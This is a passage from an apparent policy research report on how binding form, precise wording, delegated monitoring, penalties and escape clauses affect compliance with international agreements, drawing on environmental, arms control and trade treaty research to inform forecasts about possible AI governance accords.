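Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, adds that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have left, or the two may have agreed on a replacement. Agreements that everyone ignores can stay on the list for years. Swaine also doubts the signalling account, because other states seldom insist on Senate approval. Senators, not the Soviet or Russian government, demanded the treaty form for the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002. If senators insist on voting on the agreements they expect to matter most, those agreements may last longer for reasons unrelated to the vote.

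Senate approval remains a useful predictor of how long an American agreement will stay in force. Planned expiry probably explains part of the gap between treaties and executive agreements, so the gap is likely smaller for accords with no end date. Both bind the United States internationally, so the study compares two kinds of domestic approval. It includes no non-binding accords, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how much longer a binding AI treaty would last than a declaration. The figures also do not transfer easily to other countries, because almost none have a similar pair of procedures.

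### The case for non-binding accords

Governments can adopt a non-binding accord quickly because they usually do not have to ratify it. This is a considerable advantage in the United States, where the Senate approved only 19 treaties during the Obama administration. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

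Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal have argued that looser terms can suit parties with diverse interests. A non-binding form may also attract more states and bolder promises. Bodansky, in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, warns that a binding text can backfire if it leads states to stay out or promise less. Suppose ten states bind themselves to cut pollution by 10 units each and deliver 90 percent of the cuts, or 90 units in total. If thirty states instead make a non-binding promise to cut 20 units each and deliver only 30 percent, they cut 180 units, twice as much despite much lower compliance.

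Non-binding accords can also provide for serious scrutiny. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, notes that agreements vary in how they provide for review as well as in legal form. Some non-binding instruments have procedures for monitoring and even for settling disputes, while a binding treaty may have no review. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that is studying non-binding accords, started from the position that they may still produce legal effects. Some also lead to treaties, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights led to a binding covenant on civil and political rights.

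### Evidence on non-binding accords

Köppel and Sprinz made one of the few direct comparisons of binding and non-binding agreements. They studied pollution in European rivers that flow from one country into another, where the upstream country gains little from cleaning up. Their data covered 15 binding and nine non-binding agreements on water quality, and rivers with no such agreement. At stations within five kilometres of the border, they measured biological oxygen demand, the oxygen microbes use to break down organic waste such as sewage. Their models controlled for fixed differences between sites, changes common to all rivers in a given year, income, trade, democracy, membership of the European Union and other influences.

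From 1990 to 2007, binding agreements were associated with about 26 percent lower oxygen demand (a reduction of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale). The estimate for non-binding agreements was almost zero (−0.002, with a standard error of 0.05). The difference remained when Köppel and Sprinz allowed for correlated errors among rivers in the same basin or between the same two countries.

This is good evidence for binding form, with some limits. It concerns effectiveness rather than compliance, and a river can get cleaner even if some parties don't keep their promises. Governments that were already willing to pay for treatment plants may also have been readier to sign binding agreements, and the controls may not remove this selection effect. The Danube was the only basin where the first agreement was non-binding, so the sample shows little about how non-binding agreements work on their own elsewhere.

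*When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) looks for policy changes caused by specific, ambitious but non-binding goals, such as the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. From nearly 700 environmental agreements, it identifies 80 treaties with such goals and groups them into eight sets by problem. The goals could have changed policy in only two sets, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer. Even in those two, the goals mostly encouraged states that already wanted to act, or persuaded a few more to join them. But states could not have met these goals in the short term. A non-binding promise to report AI incidents within a set number of days would be much easier to keep and to check.

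Earlier findings are mixed. Köppel and Sprinz cite several case studies in which non-binding accords worked at least as well as binding ones, and Breitmeier and colleagues found that non-binding accords did better at solving the underlying problem. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* calls the comparative evidence equivocal and treats precise duties and effective procedures for non-compliance as essential. A forecaster predicting compliance should therefore give only modest weight to whether an AI accord is binding, and more to whether its parties already wanted to do what it requires.

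## Precision of commitments

Nobody can tell whether a party has complied with an accord, binding or not, unless the text makes clear what the party had to do. Abbott and colleagues consider a rule fully precise only if it specifies both the aim and the means of reaching it. A promise to halve emissions by a stated year is only partly precise by this standard because it leaves the means open.

The scale of precision has five grades. Rules in the first and most precise grade leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Rules in the second raise substantial but limited questions, and rules in the third leave the parties broad discretion. The fourth grade consists of standards, such as "do not drive recklessly", which have a clear meaning only when someone applies them to a particular case. Texts in the fifth grade are so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

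Precision differs from depth. Abbott and colleagues compare a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with the instruction "drive slowly". If drivers usually go at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40, only the vague instruction slows them down. Strictness, meaning how much a text appears to demand, differs from both. A total ban on a weapon that no party wants is strict and precise but has no depth. A long, detailed text can still be imprecise if its central duty is vague, and negotiators sometimes use detail to create exceptions that weaken a rule.

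### One AI commitment at three levels of precision

Suppose governments want AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They could write the commitment in at least three ways. The example wording does not come from any accord.

| Precision | Wording | What an observer could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Parties will promote the safe development of advanced AI | Almost nothing | What "promote", "safe" and "advanced" mean |
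| Medium | Parties will require developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before deploying them | Whether a law exists and whether developers report any tests | Which models and abilities count, and how thorough a test must be |
| High | Parties will require developers to file the results of eight listed tests with a named agency at least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use a model above an agreed size | Whether the filing is complete and on time | Whether the developer ran the tests carefully |

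A government could comply with the vague version by giving a speech. Under the middle version, critics would have something to check, but the government could reply that a model was not among the most capable or that a brief test was enough. Under the exact version, anyone who knows the filing and launch dates can spot a late filing. The agreed size would also have to be exact, and some draft AI treaties define it by the computing power used in training.

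The exact version is not necessarily the deepest, because it changes nothing if every large developer already files such results. It also exempts models that a company uses only internally, which the middle version would cover if "deploying" included internal use.

### How precision could raise compliance

Domestic legal systems can work with vague standards such as "due care" because courts apply them and build precedents. In most areas of international relations, the states that owe a duty usually interpret it themselves, so a vague duty gives a ready excuse to a government that wants to break the accord.

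The founders of the European Economic Community could combine both approaches because they had a court. They banned price-fixing agreements by name and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition, which the European Court could apply to conduct they could not foresee. Governments that do not want to give a court this much latitude ask for exact definitions, as the United States did in the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court.

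Exact wording also makes a breach easier to see. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, notes that many agreements can be read in several ways and that governments often act ambiguously on purpose, so researchers struggle to judge whether a policy complies. Compliance rates are more convincing for the rulings of international courts, which are often precise. But governments that submit to a court may already be willing to make concessions, so a high compliance rate for rulings would not show that precision caused it.

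When a breach is clear, other states can retaliate or refuse future deals without first settling what the text means. A government that expects this has more reason to comply. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argues that clear rules also have more legitimacy, which strengthens the pull towards compliance. But other states can respond only to conduct they can observe, as the case of oil tankers shows.

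### Mitchell's study of oil pollution

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its tanks with sea water as ballast and washed out the others. About 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage, clung to the tank walls, and captains pumped the mixture of oil and water overboard before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil discharged this way at a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents released.

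Governments tried to limit the discharges themselves. The amended *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954) allowed a tanker to discharge oil only when it was more than 50 miles from land. It could release at most 60 litres per mile, and at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole ballast voyage. A ship carrying 100,000 tons would have about 400 tons of residue, and its limit for the voyage was less than 7 tons.

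A later convention, MARPOL, set similar limits but also required equipment. Large tankers built after 1982 had to have segregated ballast tanks, which keep ballast water apart from the oil, and crude oil washing systems, which clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of sea water.

The equipment rules worked far better. Downs and colleagues, drawing on Mitchell's research, report that discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit between 1954 and 1978, whereas compliance with the equipment rules was almost perfect. The industry had strong financial reasons to break both. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares the two kinds of rule over the same period and among the same countries, which removes many of the selection effects found in comparisons between treaties.

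Exact wording cannot explain the difference, because a discharge limit of 60 litres per mile is at least as exact as a requirement to install a tank. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, says the later, much stronger regime had "no more specific rules" than the earlier one. Cost does not explain the difference either. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Careful handling of waste oil could save $17,000 a voyage, although some of that presumably went to the cargo's owner. Oil companies supported the discharge limits, and most shipping states objected to the equipment rules.

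The two kinds of rule differed in who could detect a breach and what they could do about it. A state needed aircraft or naval patrols to catch a ship exceeding 60 litres per mile, and only the courts of the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors could detect a breach of the total limit only in the oil-exporting countries where tankers loaded, when one arrived with suspiciously clean tanks. They could spot missing equipment in any port, and even while the ship was being built. Port authorities could then detain the ship, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine.

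Mitchell credits the success to greater transparency, credible penalties, lower costs for governments that could use existing inspection systems, and rules that prevented violations instead of merely deterring them. Downs and colleagues emphasise the penalties. These changes happened at the same time, so Mitchell's comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Installing equipment does not guarantee that crews will use it. *V.Ships Norway Fined $2 Million for Illegal Oil Discharges from Tanker* (Schuler, 2025) reports that in 2022 the crew of the tanker Swift Winchester ran a hose around the ship's pollution controls and discharged oily waste into the sea. The company found out because a junior crew member told a superintendent. The waste came from the engine room, not from ballast, but the case shows that an equipment rule can still depend on conduct that is hard to see. The International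 Maritime Organization's *Amendments to the Annex of the Protocol of 1978* partly address this by linking equipment rules to discharge rules, so that a tanker may discharge oil only if it has a monitoring and control system in operation.

A limit on how developers may train AI models would resemble the discharge limits, because training takes place inside a company's own data centres. A rule that every large data centre must install a sealed meter before it opens would be closer to the tanker equipment rules, provided that foreign inspectors could visit and penalise a centre without one.

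### What precision costs

Exact terms are harder to negotiate. A vague promise to cut pollution lets each government hope that others will do most of the cutting, whereas a table of national quotas shows how much each must cut. Exact terms can also become outdated. The eight tests in the illustrative AI commitment might miss a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw, while a general duty to test for dangerous abilities would still cover it. Negotiators can reduce this problem by putting the tests in an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty, though they then have to agree on who may amend it.

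Precision may also discourage states from joining. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. They recorded whether each text set specific quantitative targets and whether it provided for monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement and assistance. Their model controlled for the treaty's subject, how long it had been open for ratification, and whether it concerned a global public good, which tempts states to leave the effort to others.

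| Provision | Associated difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific quantitative targets | −30% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Monitoring | +6%, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6%, not statistically significant |

The model multiplies these differences, so other provisions can offset some or all of the effect of exact targets. A treaty with both targets and assistance for all members would have about 25 percent more ratifications than a treaty with neither (0.70 × 1.79 ≈ 1.25). A treaty with both targets and dispute settlement would have about 10 percent fewer than a treaty with neither.

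The 648 percent figure is too large to treat as the effect of assistance. Negotiators are most likely to offer help to developing countries when they want nearly every country to join, and such treaties would probably attract many members even without it. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge they could not remove this kind of bias. They think it may also hide some of the deterrent effect of exact targets, because negotiators who want many members may set targets that almost everyone can accept.

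The study's measure of precision is also crude. It records only whether a treaty has quantitative targets, because Bernauer and colleagues found that finer scales left too few treaties in some categories and made the coding unreliable. Treaties with such targets may also demand more of their members, so part of the 30 percent may reflect depth rather than precision. Finally, the study counts every ratification equally, whereas an AI accord's success could depend more on whether the few countries with leading developers all join than on the total number of members.

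### Deliberate vagueness and reservations

Vague wording is usually deliberate. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book, Koremenos includes precision among the features that depend on how many states are involved, how much their interests and political systems differ, and how unequal their power is. On this account, vagueness can be a rational response to disagreement, since governments that want different things can sign a text that each reads in its own way. These different readings cause problems later, when the governments have to decide whether someone has broken the agreement.

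Reservations are another way to handle disagreement, because they let a state opt out of a provision without changing the text. In Koremenos's sample, 1 percent of economic agreements and 32 percent of human rights agreements had reservations when they entered into force. The eventual shares may be higher, since states that join later can add reservations.

Koremenos found that reservations are more common in human rights agreements than in economic agreements, even though the average human rights agreement is far less precise. This suggests that reservations do not simply replace vague wording. Part of the reason for the pattern may be the number of parties. Two governments negotiating an investment treaty can rewrite a clause that one of them dislikes. A government joining a large human rights convention usually cannot, but a reservation lets it join anyway. Human rights treaties also mostly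 govern how a state treats its own people, so other parties may lose little directly when a state exempts itself.

A state that has validly excluded a clause through a reservation does not breach the treaty by ignoring that clause, however precisely it is worded.

### What precision predicts

Precise wording should raise the forecast of compliance when other parties can observe the conduct and have the means and a reason to respond. If they cannot observe it, exact wording deserves little weight, as with the discharge limits. Vague accords may lead to few proven breaches even when parties ignore them. Vagueness therefore makes "no" more likely on a forecasting question about whether anyone will formally find a party in breach, but it is also a reason to doubt that developers will change what they do.

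Much less is known about how precision affects survival. A party that has plainly broken an exact rule has to change its conduct, seek an amendment, accept the consequences or leave, whereas under a vague rule it can reinterpret its duty and stay. Precision may therefore cause some withdrawals that a vague rule would have prevented, but it can also prevent quarrels over meaning that would lead parties to leave. Comparing how long precise and vague treaties last would not show whether precision helps or hurts survival, because economic agreements are both more precise than human rights agreements and very likely to have a planned end date. Until someone separates these effects, a forecaster should not change a survival estimate because of precision alone. The main exception is an accord whose exact figures will soon be out of date and whose parties have no easy way to revise them.

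## Delegation of monitoring, disputes and penalties

Exact wording helps only if someone can discover a breach and respond to it. The parties can do this themselves or delegate it to a third party, such as an inspectorate or a court. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) define delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. The body's decisions need not be binding, and its members may be states, as on the UN Security Council. The annual G7 summits, by contrast, involve little or no delegation, because the leaders have given the group no powers in advance.

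Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of delegated authority, including the power to make new rules. Four functions matter most for predicting compliance: gathering information, interpreting the text and settling disputes, authorising penalties, and running a standing body to continue the work. An accord that is strong on one of these functions can still be weak on the others.

| Function | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
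|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Parties report on themselves, as under many human rights treaties | Private parties can raise complaints, as investors can under the treaty between the United States and El Salvador | An agency regularly inspects sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Settling disputes | Parties bargain among themselves | Arbitrators give an opinion that the parties may reject, as under the old GATT | A court gives binding rulings and hears private complaints, as the European Court of Human Rights does |
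| Authorising penalties | A committee applies peer pressure, as most human rights bodies do | A violator loses votes or benefits, as UN members can if they do not pay their dues | The Security Council imposes economic or military sanctions |
| Running a standing body | None, as with the G7 summits | The parties meet regularly, as under the Landmines Convention | A permanent organisation has its own staff, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does |

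A body does not always use its formal powers. The Security Council may enforce rulings of the International Court of Justice, but Bradley and Kelley noted in 2008 that it had never done so. Its permanent members can also veto penalties against themselves and their friends. A ruling has more force when national courts must apply it, as courts in the European Union must apply rulings of the European Court of Justice.

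The best way to gather information depends on who notices a breach. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, borrow two terms from research on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In a "police patrol", a central body looks for violations, as IAEA inspectors do. A "fire alarm" leaves the search to private parties, who complain when they find a problem. Fire alarms cost governments less, but they work only if the victims can see the breach and identify who caused it. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai uses this condition to explain why the World Trade Organization relies partly on complaints, since producers notice illegal trade barriers. The International Monetary Fund monitors its members centrally because creditor states suffer from breaches but cannot easily detect them. Few parties would be in a position to complain about breaches of a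 limit on AI training, because outsiders may never see them.

States also monitor one another without delegating the task, using seismic sensors to detect underground nuclear tests and satellites to track whaling ships. Treaties seldom mention these methods because most need no permission. Some formal review also goes beyond the treaty's text. For example, the commission that oversees the treaty on Baltic Sea pollution has reviewed how states carry out commitments made under a different organisation. A forecaster who counts only monitoring clauses will therefore miss some monitoring.

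### How monitoring works without penalties

A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why monitoring can raise compliance even when an accord has no penalties. *Time Flies*, by Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris, uses a version with simple payoffs. Suppose two governments decide each year whether to respect a limit. Each gets 4 if both comply (the reward, R) and 1 if both cheat (the punishment, P). If only one cheats, it gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the other gets 0. In any single year, each government gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

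If the two expect to deal with each other indefinitely and any breach would end cooperation for good, the choice depends on the discount factor, δ. Complying for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth T in the first year and P in every later year, or T + δP / (1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

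With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. A government will comply if it values a payoff next year at least a quarter as much as the same payoff this year.

This assumes that the victim discovers the breach before the next year's decision. If discovery takes k years, the cheater collects 5 a year for k years before cooperation ends. The condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), so the new threshold for δ is the k-th root of the old one.

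| Years until discovery | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would comply if it expected cheating to be discovered within two years, but would cheat if it expected discovery to take four. The only punishment in this example is the loss of the other side's cooperation, and monitoring makes that loss come sooner.

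Earlier discovery can deter cheating more than a harsher penalty. Suppose discovery takes four years, and a tribunal then imposes a penalty that takes 2 points from the cheater every year from then on. P falls from 1 to −1, and the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.64. Without the penalty, cutting the delay from four years to two lowers the threshold from 0.71 to 0.50.

Monitors also don't have to catch every breach. If they have a fixed chance q of discovering the cheating each year, the threshold is (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)], which here equals 1 / (1 + 3q). The threshold is 0.40 when q is 50 percent and 0.77 when q is 10 percent.

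The model's weak point is the threat to stop cooperating for ever. Carrying it out would leave the wronged government 3 points a year worse off than returning to mutual compliance, so a cheater may expect forgiveness. Koremenos (2013), in *What's left out and why?*, argues that ending all cooperation is often an excessive response, and that a limited penalty lets the agreement continue. This suggests that limited penalties help survival as well as compliance, although a government that expects to be penalised may leave first.

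The model also assumes that states are tempted to cheat. Monitoring adds little when they aren't, as with a common format for incident reports. As Koremenos explains in her 2009 working paper, the political scientist James Fearon showed that agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach when states give more weight to the future, because they bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for years.

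### How often treaties delegate

Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. Provisions on disputes and on monitoring each appear in roughly half of her later sample of 234 agreements, but these shares overstate how often states delegate authority because they include weak provisions, such as a promise to negotiate or a duty to self-report.

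The shares vary widely by subject. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, fewer than a third of environmental agreements have dispute provisions, compared with about twice that share of human rights agreements. An intergovernmental organisation has a formal role in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements. The sample has only 47 security agreements, so the 63 percent comes from a small group. Still, a treaty limiting dangerous AI systems would be in the minority among disarmament agreements if it gave no international organisation a part in monitoring.

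Penalties are less common than monitoring. Koremenos found formal provisions for punishment in 77 of the 234 agreements.

| Subject | Agreements | With formal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |

She counts a formal right to complain to the Security Council as a punishment provision, so some of the 77 depend on a body whose permanent members can block action. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the sample that formally offers a reward for compliance. The average agreement does not create an intergovernmental body, so a permanent AI agency would be more ambitious than what most treaties set up.

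### Penalties that states leave informal

A treaty may lack a penalty clause because it does not need one, for example when two neighbouring states agree to fight fires along their border and both want the fires put out. In other cases the parties need some way to punish breaches but prefer not to write it into the treaty.

Nobody can observe an unwritten provision directly, so Koremenos looked for treaties that ought to have a penalty clause but do not. She first estimated how the problem behind an agreement affects its chance of having one. On average, a temptation to cheat raised that chance by 29 percentage points. A commitment problem, in which a government may later want to go back on its promise, raised it by 43. Agreements between two states were 20 points less likely to have a penalty clause, probably because each state can retaliate against the other. Her model classified 85 percent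 of the agreements correctly.

It also identified 13 agreements that had at least an even chance of containing a penalty clause but had none. They include the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, a convention against financing terrorism and an agreement on wheat. Koremenos expected such treaties to have more varied members, who would find it hard to agree on one penalty in advance. She also expected larger differences in power between members, because strong states like to decide case by case whom to punish.

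The data partly support her. On a 21-point scale of democracy, the gap between the most and least democratic members averaged 18.6 points in the treaties without the expected clause and 12.1 in those with it. Larger differences in military strength were also associated with missing clauses, but larger differences in wealth were associated with written ones. These tests are small. The first has data for only seven of the 13 treaties, and the second covers 28 agreements.

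A missing clause could also mean that governments wanted credit for signing and never intended to enforce the treaty. Koremenos found some form of enforcement for five of the 13 agreements and one fairly clear failure, a convention on nature protection in the Americas, which leaves seven unresolved. She suggests that a lack of visible punishment may show that the threat is working. This is possible but hard to test, because an unenforced treaty would look the same if its parties had no wish to break it.

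The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is not in the sample, provides more detailed evidence. Koremenos infers that joining the treaty exposes a state to punishment. The treaty has no penalty clause, yet the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran after the IAEA reported concerns about its nuclear programme. The United States offered North Korea two reactors and 500,000 tons of oil a year to freeze its programme, and later threatened further isolation and sanctions. States outside the treaty generally faced a weaker response. India and Israel built nuclear weapons without comparable penalties, and the United States put little pressure on Argentina and Brazil over their weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. The comparison supports Koremenos's inference, but it covers few countries, and the United States had other reasons to treat some of them gently.

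Informal punishment is also selective. Russia and China protected Syria from Security Council sanctions after the IAEA reported likely violations. In 1975 West Germany secretly agreed to help Brazil build eight nuclear power plants, even though the treaty favors members and Brazil had not joined. American officials considered strong sanctions, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger objected to treating a close ally that way.

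When an AI accord has no penalty clause, a forecaster should ask who would have both the means and a reason to punish a breach. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, so informal enforcement through the Council would be a much more credible threat to smaller states than to either of them. Private groups may fill part of the gap. Koremenos cites Simmons's argument that citizens use human rights treaties to sue and lobby their own governments, but this works only where courts and campaigners have some freedom.

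### Whether enforcement deters states from joining

Treaties with enforcement mechanisms more often show measurable effects, but strong enforcement could also keep states out. A government unsure whether it can comply has more to lose from joining if a breach would bring a penalty. On this view, adding a tribunal improves compliance among the states that join but deters those whose conduct negotiators most want to change.

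In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor tested the idea on 95 American policy elites with an average of 22 years' experience, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and business executives. Each person read about a proposed trade agreement and rated the chance that they would sign it. Participants were randomly assigned one of two versions. In one, an independent mechanism would promptly take some of the treaty's benefits away from a violator. In the other, the treaty had no formal way to punish anyone. The researchers then told participants there was a 50 percent chance that the United States would be unable to comply, and asked them to rate their chance of signing again.

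At first, 61 of the 95 put their chance of signing above 60 percent. After learning of the risk, only 36 did, and the average estimate fell by about 15 percentage points. The fall was only 3 points larger among people who had read the version with enforcement, and that difference was not statistically significant. It should have been much larger if fear of formal penalties were the reason, so most of the reluctance must have had another source, such as concern for the country's reputation or fear of informal retaliation.

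A second result fits that explanation. Willingness to sign fell about 11 points more among the most patient people than among the least patient, even after allowing for attitudes to risk. Damage to a reputation builds up over years, so it should worry patient people more. The researchers measured patience by asking each person to choose 20 times between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60. However, they could not assign patience at random, and patient people may differ in other ways.

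The experiment split fewer than 100 people between two versions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of enforcement. Both groups also read a reminder that breaking the agreement could harm the country's credibility, which may have reduced the added effect of a formal penalty. Officials who tried out the questions judged automatic enforcement and financial penalties unrealistic, so the researchers chose the strongest penalty that seemed believable for a trade agreement. The result may not hold for severe sanctions, security treaties or officials in other countries.

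Other evidence suggests that enforcement provisions deter states from joining only modestly. Bernauer and colleagues found no significant link between enforcement provisions and the number of states that ratified environmental treaties, and found that treaties with dispute settlement had more ratifications. Enforcement can attract members, since each state gains more from joining if it expects the others to comply. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people were more willing to join an agreement if it had an enforcement mechanism.

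Dropping penalties from an AI treaty may therefore do little to win over a government that doubts it can comply. Making the duty easier to meet would address that doubt more directly, but the treaty would then require somewhat less of its members. The experiment also suggests that officials take even unenforced promises seriously when they can foresee breaking them.

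## Escape clauses and fixed terms

A government that expects trouble keeping a promise may still sign an agreement that gives it a lawful way to cope. Suppose two countries cap their tariffs on each other's steel at 5 percent. Three years later, cheap imports are driving one country's mills towards bankruptcy, and its government wants a tariff of 25 percent.

An escape clause would let the government charge 25 percent for, say, two years if it could show serious injury to the industry. It would then return to 5 percent, and the treaty would stay in force throughout. A renegotiation clause would have both governments negotiate again, and they might agree on a new cap of 10 percent. If the treaty had a fixed term of ten years, the cap would then lapse for both countries unless they renewed it, but this would do little to help a government that was in difficulty in the third year. A withdrawal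 clause would let the government leave the treaty permanently.

A state that uses an escape clause properly is still complying with the treaty, even when it departs from the main rule. If a treaty caps a tariff at 5 percent, "Will the tariff exceed 5 percent?" is therefore a different forecasting question from "Will either party breach the treaty?"

Escape clauses are less common than end dates. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, report that 24 percent of human rights agreements in an early random sample had an escape clause, but only 5.4 percent of economic agreements did. Trade agreements are the main exception to the low economic figure, since almost all of them include some form of escape clause. The two provisions may be substitutes. Most economic agreements have an end date, and Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites the lawyer Richard Bilder's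 point that parties to a short agreement, or one that is easy to leave, have less need of more specific protection.

### A model of costly escape

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, built a model to explain why trade negotiators want escape clauses. In the model, two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma decide each year whether to keep their trade barriers at the agreed level. The gain from raising barriers in a given year, B, depends on how hard domestic firms are pressing for protection, and a price shock or a change in electoral politics can suddenly increase it. Each government knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or how much either will face in later years.

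Without an escape clause, any breach ends cooperation for good. The treaty is safe only if both governments would resist the largest temptation they could ever face:

δ > B_max / (B_max + R − P)

δ is again the discount factor, while R and P are now averages over calm and difficult years. With R = 4 and P = 1, a temptation that never exceeds 1 requires a discount factor above 0.25. If the temptation can reach 12, the requirement rises to 0.80, however rare such years are.

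An escape clause gives a government a third option, which is to raise its barriers for a year, accept a penalty k, and return to compliance the next year. The penalty could be compensation to the other country or a cut in some other tariff. The other government does not retaliate, because it may want to use the clause itself one day.

A government complies when B is less than k, the price of raising its barriers while staying in the treaty. When B is larger, it wants to raise them and must either pay k or abandon the treaty. It pays if k is no higher than K, the most that keeping the treaty is worth to it.

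### Why the price of escape matters

Suppose K is 10. The gain from breaking the steel cap is 1 in ordinary years (80 percent of years), 4 in hard years (15 percent) and 15 in crisis years (5 percent).

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Hard year | Crisis year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Escape | Escape | Escape | The treaty lasts, but the government never observes the cap |
| 2 | Comply | Escape | Escape | The government observes the cap in 80 percent of years |
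| 6 | Comply | Comply | Escape | The government observes the cap in 95 percent of years |
| 12 | Comply | Comply | Abandon the treaty | The cap holds until the first crisis |

In a crisis year, abandoning the treaty is worth 15 to the government and complying is worth 10. At a price of 6, using the escape clause is worth 15 − 6 + 10 = 19, where the 10 is the value of keeping the treaty. At a price of 12, using the clause is worth only 13, so the government abandons the treaty. At any price above 4 and up to 10, the government would use the clause only in crises and would keep the treaty.

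An escape clause that is too burdensome to use can greatly reduce a treaty's chance of survival. With a 5 percent chance of a crisis each year, such a treaty has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years if only one government is at risk, and about a 36 percent chance if both face the same independent risk. The example keeps K fixed for simplicity. In the full model, K depends on how often both governments escape, because a treaty that both constantly suspend is hardly worth preserving.

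The model implies that an escape clause must require a smaller payment from impatient governments, because they value future cooperation less and so have a lower K. It also implies that the treaty does not need a strong enforcer, because a government that wants to keep the treaty has its own reason to pay. An international body only has to confirm the payment and tell the other parties.

Rosendorff and Milner assume that political pressure comes from outside the agreement. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* challenges this assumption. An industry that knows its government can suspend a tariff cap, for example, may lobby harder for a suspension. Governments may also exaggerate the pressure they face. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) consider governments with private information about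 that pressure. They find that limiting how soon a government can use the escape clause again may leave all the governments better off.

### Evidence from trade

Governments use escape clauses more when doing so carries lighter penalties. Article XIX of the GATT allowed a member to suspend a tariff commitment when imports seriously injured an industry, but exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Members used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Governments may impose anti-dumping duties on goods that foreign firms sell at less than fair value without facing such demands or retaliation. They invoked the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970 to about the mid-1990s. When governments created the World Trade Organization, they tried to draw members back to Article XIX by barring retaliation for the first three years of each use.

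This comparison fits the model, although the two procedures also have different legal tests. Research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, which Helfer summarises, is harder to reconcile with the model. Compensation and retaliation under Article XIX declined to a trivial role. Members came to rely instead on requiring a state to prove that special circumstances justified its suspension, a claim other states could challenge before the WTO. So the risk of losing a legal case, as well as a payment, may deter abuse. An AI accord with an escape clause but no one to review its use would have neither deterrent.

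Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether states are more willing to make a commitment when they can escape it. They compared states with and without a domestic anti-dumping law, which a state needs before it can use the WTO's anti-dumping rules. States with such a law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Joining the WTO also made states more likely to adopt an anti-dumping law, so Kucik and Reinhardt used a statistical correction for causation in both directions. Even so, governments that already planned to open their markets may have passed the law in preparation, and no correction is certain to rule this out.

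Moore and Zanardi (2006), in *Does Antidumping Use Contribute to Trade Liberalization?*, found much less support. They studied whether anti-dumping activity in 35 countries from 1988 to 2004 was followed by tariff cuts over the next five years. They found very little evidence of this in the 27 developing countries and weak, inconsistent evidence in the developed ones. India, for instance, imposed duties in about two thirds of its anti-dumping cases and cut its average tariff by 52 percent, while China imposed them in only about a quarter of its cases and cut its average tariff by 70 percent.

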